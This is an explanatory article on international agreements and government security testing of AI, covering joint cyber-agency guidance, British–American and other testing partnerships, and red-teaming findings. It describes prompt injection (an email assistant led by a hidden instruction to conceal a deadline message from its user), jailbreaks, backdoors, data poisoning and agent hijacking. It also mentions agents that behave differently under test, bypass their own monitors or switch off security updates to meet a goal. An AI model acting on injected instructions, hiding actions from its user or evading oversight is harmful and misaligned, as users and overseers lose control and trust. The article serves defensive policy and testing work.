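# International agreements on security testing and cybersecurity of AI systems

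## What is security testing of AI, and what kinds of agreement deal with it?

Security testing of artificial intelligence means trying to find out how someone could attack an AI system, or how far the system would help an attacker against other people. Developers test their own products. Since 2023 governments have also tested them, and have agreed, in pairs and larger groups, to run tests together, publish common security advice and share findings. Almost all of these agreements are voluntary. They deal mostly with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line).

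The agreements aim to protect the AI system and the people who rely on it, and also to protect everyone else from people who use the system as a tool, for example to break into computers. Government testers often pursue both aims in a single assessment of one model, but the two aims involve different attackers and even different configurations of the model. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

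### Basic types of attack

Much of the vocabulary of AI security testing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to deny other people the use of the system (availability), make its output serve the attacker's own ends (integrity), or obtain information it holds, such as training data, a user's documents or the model's parameters (privacy). A fourth goal, "misuse enablement", is to get round the owner's restrictions so that the system produces something harmful to others.

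Some attacks happen before the model has any users. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, and an attacker who controls a little of that text can poison the training data. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a publisher distributes a training set as a list of web addresses, and the attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, so that a particular word or phrase later triggers the behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker can also offer other developers a ready-made model with a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive further training.

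Attackers can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A thief can break into the developer's servers, or can send the model many queries and build an imitation from the answers. Theft of the weights affects both aims, because the developer loses a secret and the thief gains a copy without the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief can also retrain the copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.

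Most of the testing in these agreements, however, concerns models in use, and it mainly covers two attacks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or a document. The victim is usually the user, and the attacker is a stranger who may never log in to the system. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards (its training, filters and monitoring) should prevent. Here the attacker is normally the user, and the victim is a third party.

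Prompt injection has proved hard to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix SQL injection permanently because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't keep them apart because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from a single stream of text that contains both the developer's instructions and the stranger's text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that designers should plan to limit the damage.

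### One mailbox, three tests

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to look through the day's email for anything urgent. The assistant opens the mailbox with its email tool. One message looks like ordinary marketing but contains an instruction to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both and gives the user a harmless-looking list. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant.

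The scenario comes from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), that collected attacks on 13 models in 41 such settings. The competition was a **vulnerability test**, which measures how often an attacker can turn the assistant against its user. An attack normally counted as a success only if a program found that the assistant had taken the harmful action and a second judge found no hint of the attack in the visible reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, with success rates between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

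Dziemian and colleagues treat these percentages as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But a low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

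Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%. The formula would have predicted near certainty, so the attacks evidently worked much better for some tasks than for others.

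The choice of attacks matters even more than their number. In the same work, CAISI and British testers wrote new attacks against one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and tried them on tasks they had not used while writing them. The most effective known attack had worked 11% of the time, while the most effective new one worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the result still shows that a test using only published attacks measures little beyond resistance to those attacks.

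An attacker could also open an account with the same assistant and ask it to write the deceptive email, or a program that steals passwords. A **safeguard test** measures whether the model refuses, whether a jailbreak changes its answer, and how useful the answer would be. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes such a test of a Chinese open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Testers gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten technical tasks in building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Those tasks were not worded in an openly malicious way, and professional defenders do similar work, so it is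 hard to decide which requests a safeguard should block.

Measuring refusal is only worthwhile if the model could do harm. A **capability test** measures how much damage the model could do without safeguards, so testers switch off the safeguards they can. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and compared it with American models, using versions of those models without the outer filters that the public versions have. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one part of the test, a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to attack. The exercise starts with the intruder already inside the network, which is where our email attack might end. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished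 the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, but the model helped with every exploit task. Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so misusing the model is at least as easy as a safeguard test suggests. The capability result is closer to what a determined attacker could do with the model.

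### AI institutes and cyber agencies

Two kinds of public body do most of this work. One is the national AI institute, which measures models. UK AISI began testing in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and by December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models. Until then, as its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states, it had shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was also called a "safety institute" until that year. CAISI sits within NIST and is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

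In practice, access limits what an institute can do. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release or with its filters off. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. An institute doesn't need that cooperation if the model's weights are open. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and running it on its own servers.

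Cyber agencies approach the problem from the perspective of the people who build and run computer systems. They warn of threats, help with serious incidents and publish advice. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency; in the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a similar advisory role. The advice that David C passes on for our email assistant is typical. While the assistant is processing a message from a stranger, it should have no more power than the designer would give that stranger, so it should not be able to delete files or forward other mail. This reduces what an attacker gains by fooling the model, but doesn't make the model harder to fool. An institute would not see the improvement in its attack success rate unless it tested the whole product.

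The work of CAISI and UK AISI overlaps. Both took part in the competition with the email scenario, and both received the full set of attacks. Such data is worth pooling across borders. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, so an attack that testers find in one country is often a warning for users of different models elsewhere.

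### Kinds of agreement

Governments have several forms to choose from when they put such cooperation on paper. What separates them is whom they bind, and how firmly.

| Form | Whom it binds | How firmly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Nobody; agencies recommend practices to developers and operators | No legal duty, unless a law or contract adopts the text | Guidelines of November 2023 on secure AI development |
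| Memorandum of understanding | The governments or institutes that sign, usually two | Normally a statement of intent; either side can walk away | UK–US agreement of April 2024 |
| Network of institutes | Member institutes | Members cooperate by consent, project by project | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Declaration | Governments, and sometimes companies, that sign | Politically; a signatory that breaks its word risks its reputation | Paris Call of November 2026 |
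| Treaty | States that consent to it, usually by ratification | Under international law | None in the timeline below |

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name, so a "memorandum" can be a treaty if the parties mean it to be. To judge whether they do, lawyers look at the verbs ("shall" suggests a duty, "will" an intention) and at clauses on ratification and disputes.

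A document can use strong wording without being a treaty. In the Paris Call, as published in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards. But the Dutch government classed the document as a diplomatic statement, and the Élysée published it as a press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Company executives signed it alongside heads of government, but companies cannot be parties to a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines one. A treaty applies to them only through the laws that its member states pass.

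Guidance has the least formal authority. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that NIST's guidance is voluntary and has no force of law. Such guidance can still have more practical effect than a declaration if large customers write it into their contracts.

Nearly everything in the following chapters is a coalition instrument, an agreement among willing states, sometimes with companies, that binds no one outside the group. The main steps so far, most of them from the public log of UK AISI, are these:

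- **November 2023:** UK AISI starts testing frontier models, and cyber agencies led by the NCSC and CISA publish joint guidelines on secure AI development.
- **April 2024:** The British and American institutes agree to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff.
- **November 2024:** The two institutes publish a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they ran before its release, and the international network of institutes holds its first meeting.
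- **July 2025:** Institutes from several countries publish a joint exercise in testing AI agents, covering data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity.
- **July 2026:** UK AISI and CAISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after its release.
- **November 2026:** Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call.

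## What have cyber agencies agreed that a secure AI system needs?

Cyber agencies jointly published the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, about four months before the British and American institutes agreed to test models together. The guidelines set out measures for anyone who builds an AI system or puts one on the market. The NCSC and CISA led the work, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) gives the total as 23 agencies from 18 countries, which do not include China or India. Five of the countries are members of the Five Eyes intelligence and cyber partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The others are Chile, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea.

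The NCSC announced that the foreign agencies would "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines. This means that each agency recommends them to organisations in its own country, but its state takes on no obligation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies helped draft the guidelines, which CISA (2023) presented as a complement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made in the United States. The companies' help probably made the measures more practical, but it also means the guidelines are unlikely to contain anything the largest developers would have found hard to accept.

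The guidelines are mainly for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. They cover every kind of machine learning, from fraud detection to chatbots. If a small software company builds an email assistant on a large developer's model, both are providers. The NCSC and its partners want the provider of each component to take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, because those users usually can't see enough of the system to judge the risks. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

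The measures describe in the present tense what a careful provider does ("You treat logs as sensitive data"), rather than using the "shall" of a treaty.

### The four stages

The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The example of the email assistant that hid a message about a contract deadline shows what their measures would change in practice and where they would not help.

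At the design stage, the provider first asks whether AI is the right tool for the task. It then draws up a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how they could do it and whom an attack would hurt. For the email assistant, the possible attackers include anyone who can send the user a message. Next, the provider restricts what the AI component can do, gives each part of the system only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege), makes the most secure settings the default and has users opt in to riskier functions.

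Summarising email requires only permission to read it, so a provider that followed the guidelines would not let the assistant change anything in the mailbox. The attack from the competition would then partly fail, because the assistant could not mark the contract message as read and the user would still see it as unread in the inbox. But the assistant could still leave the message out of the summary, because file permissions do not control what the model includes in its output.

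Providers also choose a model at this stage. A simpler model may be easier to interpret and audit than a large one. The agencies advise providers to check the security of any outside model supplier and to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, because just loading the file can run a program hidden in it. Providers should scan the file and open it in an isolated environment.

**Development.** The agencies ask providers to hold suppliers to the same security standards as their own software, and to keep an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier fails to meet them. Providers should also keep track of everything an attacker might want. For the email assistant, this includes the logs, which may contain private mail, and the developer's standing instructions to the model, which could show an attacker what tools the assistant has. The agencies also ask for documentation of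 training data, intended uses, guardrails and likely failures, along with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

The agencies also ask providers to record technical debt, the shortcuts that save programmers time now but cause trouble later, and to plan for the risks. They expect a lot of it in AI because development is fast and there are few settled protocols.

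During **deployment**, the provider protects the model against theft, whether someone breaks in to copy it or reconstructs it by querying it. The provider restricts access to the weights, monitors the query interface for extraction attempts, and shares hashes so customers can check that they have the genuine model. It also prepares for incidents and gives customers good audit logs at no extra charge. With these logs, the user who missed the deadline could at least find out afterwards which message the assistant had opened and what it did next.

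The main demand for testing also comes at this stage. Providers should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming", and should tell users about known limitations. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers. A red team for the email assistant would send it hostile messages, much as the competitors did.

**Operation and maintenance.** After release, the provider monitors the system for changes in behaviour and logs its inputs as far as privacy law allows. Privacy limits matter for an email assistant because its inputs include other people's messages. The provider also installs updates automatically by default, and treats a major change to the model, data or prompts as a new version that must be tested again. Otherwise, a new model could make the assistant easier to fool without the small company noticing. The agencies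 suggest that suppliers let customers try a changed model in advance.

Most of these measures protect the system and its users. Only a few lines address misuse by users, mainly through output guardrails, prohibited uses and controls against malicious deployment. Safety tests are outside the scope of the guidelines. A provider could follow nearly all of the guidelines and still release a model that is very good at helping people break into computers.

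### Guidance since 2023

Most later joint texts cover narrower subjects, and they increasingly address the organisations that buy and run AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led one of them, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which builds on the 2023 guidelines and on an Australian-led text of January 2024, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. The NSA-led guidance is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends that they require a threat model from the developer, inspect an imported model in a separate, secure zone before letting it into the company network, and require two people acting together for access to the weights. It does not apply to companies that only use an AI service hosted by someone else, as many would with an email assistant.

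A year later, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) addressed poisoned training data. An attacker can buy expired web domains listed in a public dataset and replace their content. The agencies say that controlling enough of a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. An inexpensive defence is for the dataset's publisher to record a hash of every item, so that whoever downloads an item can discard it if the hash doesn't match. This works only for datasets whose content is fixed. Wikipedia changes all the time, and an attacker can make edits just before one of its scheduled snapshots, leaving volunteers too little time to undo them. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or freeze edits long enough for review.

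Material collected from the open web is even harder to check, because it has no original to compare against and no trusted editor. The NSA and its partners say they can't yet prescribe precise filtering methods, and they advise organisations without the resources for proper checks not to use such datasets for now. They also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate from data and model suppliers. But the certificate would cover only compromised data the supplier knows about, so a supplier could truthfully sign it without having checked carefully.

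In December 2025 the agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets stricter limits than the earlier texts on what AI should be used for. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and a human should remain involved wherever AI actively controls equipment. Operators should send data out to the AI system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network, and they should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

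The 2026 guidance on AI agents comes closest to the email assistant. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), which led the work, dates it to 1 May. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five groups:

- **Privileges:** an agent has more access than its task requires. One of the agencies' examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
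- **Design and configuration:** a system checks permissions once, when it starts, and goes on relying on the answer after circumstances have changed.
- **Behaviour:** an agent achieves its goal in a harmful way. Told to keep a system running as much as possible, it might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** agents trust one another, so a false or malicious output from one spreads to the rest.
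- **Accountability:** several agents contribute to a decision, and afterwards nobody can work out which of them caused the error.

The agencies illustrate the first group with an agent that handles purchasing. To save effort, a company gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and thereby gains the agent's powers to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because the attacker gets it to use authority that the attacker lacks.

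ASD's ACSC and its partners conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say that a person should approve high-impact actions, and that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Taken literally, the first recommendation would rule out our email assistant for most businesses, because a mailbox that contains contracts is sensitive. It also differs from current practice, since the same agencies write in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An organisation that already relies on an agent for sensitive work will find the detailed measures on access and approval more useful than the advice to avoid such work.

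In the next joint text, on 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned company leaders about a different danger. They said frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, so an organisation that takes weeks to install a security update runs a growing risk. The agency heads asked companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, install updates faster, replace unsupported systems, control access more tightly, and rehearse their plans for a breach. They also encouraged defenders to use AI.

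The statement is about attackers who use AI as a tool, but its recommendations are mainly for their potential victims. The agencies also appeal to vendors, but they don't ask model developers for any particular test or safeguard. This is a reasonable priority for the threat they describe, because attackers can run open-weight models without any developer's filters, and an up-to-date system is harder to break into whichever model the intruder uses.

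| Date | Subject | Co-signing agencies | Main new demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI systems from design to maintenance | 23 agencies from 18 countries, led by the NCSC and CISA | Providers take responsibility for the security of users down the supply chain |
| April 2024 | Running AI systems built by others | NSA, CISA and FBI (US); agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Developers supply a threat model; operators re-evaluate the system after each model change |
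| May 2025 | Training and operating data | NSA, CISA and FBI; agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Buyers check data against hashes and consider requiring certificates from suppliers |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | CISA, NSA and FBI; agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK | Vendors disclose embedded AI, and operators can switch it off |
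| May 2026 | AI agents | CISA and NSA; agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Agents do only low-risk tasks, and people approve high-impact actions |
| June 2026 | Attackers who use AI | CISA and NSA; agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Executives treat faster updates and smaller exposure as urgent |

The agreement among 18 countries thus covers general principles. Each of the later texts in the table has signatories from four to seven countries, and Germany and the Netherlands are the only ones outside the Five Eyes. Other countries may well agree with the details or have their own national guidance, but they have not signed these documents.

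Individual governments have also built on the joint work. In July 2026 ASD's ACSC (2026) referred Australian organisations to the guidance on agents, and recommended live monitoring and a way to stop an agent. In a September 2026 advisory that appears in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) and names only American agencies as authors, those agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning that they train their own models on the American models' answers. The 2023 guidelines cover this kind of theft, which is done by querying a model, in a few lines.

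### Testing and reports of flaws

Cyber agencies have made their requests for testing more detailed since 2023. In the first guidelines, they asked for an evaluation before release. In 2024 the NSA and its partners also asked for outside experts to audit a system and try to break into it before it goes live, and for a full evaluation whenever the operator changes the model. For industrial systems, CISA and its partners describe a sequence in which operators test the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on a realistic copy that may include real hardware, and only then in the working plant.

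ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend red teaming agents in a closed environment, with tests at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. They advise testers to sample many responses to the same prompt, since a single response may not reveal what an agent can do. CAISI's hijacking tests, in which repeated attempts raised the success rate, support this advice. The agencies also ask operators to test regularly whether an agent can bypass its own monitors and approval steps.

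The agencies acknowledge that these tests are still weak. Small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's result, and test conditions capture only part of real use. Agents may also behave differently during a test. ASD's ACSC and its partners say such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. So they ask organisations to limit the damage an agent could do, whatever its test results.

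The most useful request about flaws that outsiders find is still one from 2023, when the NCSC and its partners asked providers to give security researchers consent to look for vulnerabilities and report them. Without that consent, a researcher who sends hostile emails to a live assistant may be breaking its terms of use, or even a law against computer misuse. The agencies also asked providers to fix reported problems quickly and, where necessary, publish a bulletin to warn others.

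CISA and its partners went further in 2025 by calling on vendors of industrial AI to tell customers about any sign that the system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if nobody has attacked it. This suits AI better than the usual definition of a vulnerability. If the email assistant sometimes overlooked urgent messages without any hostile instruction, an ordinary list of software flaws might never include the problem, but the user would still miss the deadline. The agencies let each vendor decide what counts as a sign, and they don't say how soon it should notify customers.

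### No pass mark and no duty

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), published the day after the guidelines, called them "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts. The agencies would partly agree. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that their own five actions "are not new", and the guidance on agents treats AI security as part of ordinary cyber security. Old advice can still be useful if many organisations haven't followed it. Least privilege, for example, is decades old, and it would have prevented half of the attack on our mailbox.

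The guidelines' lack of a pass mark is a more serious problem. In the email competition, attacks worked about 17 times as often on the weakest model as on the most resistant one, yet both developers could say that they had carried out an "appropriate and effective" evaluation without contradicting the guidelines. The 2024 text also says that security results after a model change should be "within acceptable limits", but leaves the operator to define those limits. The industrial guidance does contain figures, but they come from an invented example in which a company sets its own targets for AI, which are to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and to cut downtime by 25%.

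Agencies have good reason not to set a single threshold for every developer, because an attack success rate is meaningful only for a particular set of attacks. CAISI and British testers raised the rate sharply just by writing better attacks. If the agencies had fixed a threshold in 2023, developers could have passed by training their models to resist that year's attacks.

This argument doesn't justify the absence of a duty, however. A government could require developers to test against current attacks and publish the results without saying what result is good enough. The guidelines recommend that providers be clear with users about limitations, but not that they publish test results. They also contain no procedure for a provider to show an agency that it has followed them. CISA and its partners state in their disclaimer that the document does not "impose requirements" and that all actions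 under it are voluntary.

A buyer can turn the guidance into an obligation by writing it into a contract, and the agencies encourage this. The NSA and its partners tell operators to consider security requirements when they draw up contracts. CISA and its partners list terms that an industrial buyer should seek, including a clear description of the AI features in a product, a list of its software components, limits on the use of the buyer's data and the power to disable AI functions. A law firm that bought the email assistant could similarly require the supplier to test every new version against an agreed set of hostile emails, report how many succeeded and give notice of any new attack within three days. If the supplier failed to do so, the firm could claim damages or cancel the contract. The guidance would give the firm the topics for such a clause, but the firm would have to set the figures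 and find the attacks itself.

How well contracts protect buyers depends on who is buying. The NSA and its partners wrote the 2025 data guidance largely for American federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, which are large enough to insist on terms. Small firms usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and private users always do. Contracts therefore give the least protection to the users who, in the view of the NCSC and its partners, can't be expected to assess the system themselves. The 2023 guidelines placed responsibility on providers for the sake of these users.

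Technical standards could reach more of them, because a supplier that adopts a standard normally applies it to the whole product, not just to one customer's copy. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline cyber security requirements for AI, and the agencies refer readers to these requirements in the industrial guidance and the guidance on agents.

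## Which governments test AI models in pairs, and on what terms?

Cyber agencies ask developers and operators to test AI systems, while national AI institutes do some of the testing themselves under bilateral agreements. The closest partnership is between the United States and the United Kingdom, whose institutes have worked together since April 2024. The United Kingdom has a similar agreement with Canada, and the United States has agreements with Japan and South Korea.

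These agreements are all statements of intent, and none gives a government the right to examine a company's model. Two governments that agree to test together can be left with no model to test if the developer withholds it, whether by its own choice or at its government's request. The UK faced both problems in September 2026.

### The British–American partnership

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, as the US Department of Commerce announced. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges, and share information across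 all their activities.

The joint test is the only countable item on the list. It is modest, because testers can use a public model without special access. The promise to explore staff exchanges is even weaker, because two institutes could fulfil it by discussing an exchange once and deciding against it.

The promise to share information applies only as far as national laws and the institutes' contracts allow. If a developer shows UK AISI how its filters work under a contract that forbids disclosure, the memorandum gives the American institute no right to see the details. The institutes also agreed to share model access, according to UK AISI's public log, and the same limit presumably applies there.

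The institutes went further than they had promised by running their first joint test, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, before the model's release. A few months earlier, the American institute had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

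In September 2025 the two governments included the partnership in a much larger Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers nuclear energy, fusion and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers the institutes in one clause at the end of the list on AI. Their shared mission is now "to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practices in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange talent. The commitment to exchange staff is firmer than in 2024, but the clause does not mention joint tests.

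The new deal didn't cancel the old memorandum, since the governments wrote that they didn't intend it to affect existing agreements. But it tied the institutes' work to trade, because it takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement between the two countries. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials, and that the British government said it wanted to resume talks promptly.

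The institutes kept working together anyway, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a publicly accessible model of the kind named in the 2024 memorandum. Their cooperation evidently depends more on their working relationship than on the Technology Prosperity Deal. But a dispute over food standards can now hold up an agreement on AI testing, which was not true of the 2024 memorandum.

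### Canada, Japan and South Korea

The UK and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards:** the two countries will collaborate on interoperable standards, so that organisations in both can recognise and adopt the same security practices, and will pick priorities for common international standards.
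- **Information sharing:** they will improve their arrangements for sharing information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, and exchange lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.
- **Technical cooperation:** they will set up regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

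The wording on joint model testing is the weakest of the three areas. The most practical change is probably the use of Five Eyes channels, because the intelligence partners already have ways of handling secret material. An institute that finds a serious weakness could warn its counterpart without publishing anything, though it would still have to respect any contract with the developer.

The American agreement with Japan is set out in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), dated 28 October 2025. Its clause on the two countries' institutes closely follows the British one but gives industry more emphasis. The institutes are to study specific applications as well as advanced models, "to drive continued AI adoption". The memorandum also took effect on signature, so it does not depend on progress in trade talks.

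The United States signed a deal with South Korea in the same month, which the White House announced in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The deal is also non-binding, and the two countries' institutes are to work together on measurement and standards, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. The two governments later agreed to set up a working group to carry out the deal.

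The table compares the four agreements with the most detailed published terms. Italics mark the verbs that show how much the governments promised.

| Agreement | Institutes' work | Joint testing | Sensitive information | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | *Develop* a shared approach to evaluation; *collaborate* on research; *explore* staff exchanges | *Perform* at least one joint test of a public model | *Share* information, within laws and contracts | No terms in the official summary |
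| US–UK technology deal, September 2025 | *Work towards* best practices in measurement and standards; *exchange* talent | None | No specific clause for the institutes | Written notice; 180 days unless the two sides agree a date |
| US–Japan technology deal, October 2025 | *Work towards* best practices in measurement and standards; *improve* understanding of models and applications | None | No specific clause for the institutes | Written notice; 180 days unless the two sides agree a date |
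| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | *Collaborate* on standards; *establish* regular exchanges on capabilities and methods; *explore* staff exchanges | *Explore* coordinated evaluations | *Enhance* sharing, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | No terms in the joint statement |

None of the four agreements sets a yearly number of tests or a deadline for sharing findings, and none requires the results to be published. In both technology deals, the governments also state that the deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money. A government can therefore stop cooperating whenever it wants, as the United States did when it suspended the British deal, so the notice period has little practical effect.

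### What the British and American institutes found in 2025

The best public evidence of what the partnership achieves is two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025, six days before the technology deal. Both companies had let CAISI and UK AISI look for weaknesses in their products and safeguards.

In July of that year CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. The team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. But when it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could reach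 during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

From May, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons or cause similar harm. The testers attacked a prototype, then attacked it again after OpenAI strengthened it, with meetings about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. Some required further training of its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content.

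OpenAI gives no repair times for UK AISI's reports, so the one-business-day figure applies only to CAISI's two flaws. Retraining a classifier probably takes longer than fixing ordinary software, and the company then has to check that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests. By the end of the work, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Its testers could still find attacks that worked across many harmful requests, but they had to use sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

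Anthropic asked both US CAISI and UK AISI to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five examples of what they found but doesn't give the total number of flaws or how long repairs took. After one jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than make a quicker repair that would have blocked only that one.

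| Tested system | Testers | Flaws reported | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, security of the product | CAISI | 2 | Within one business day |
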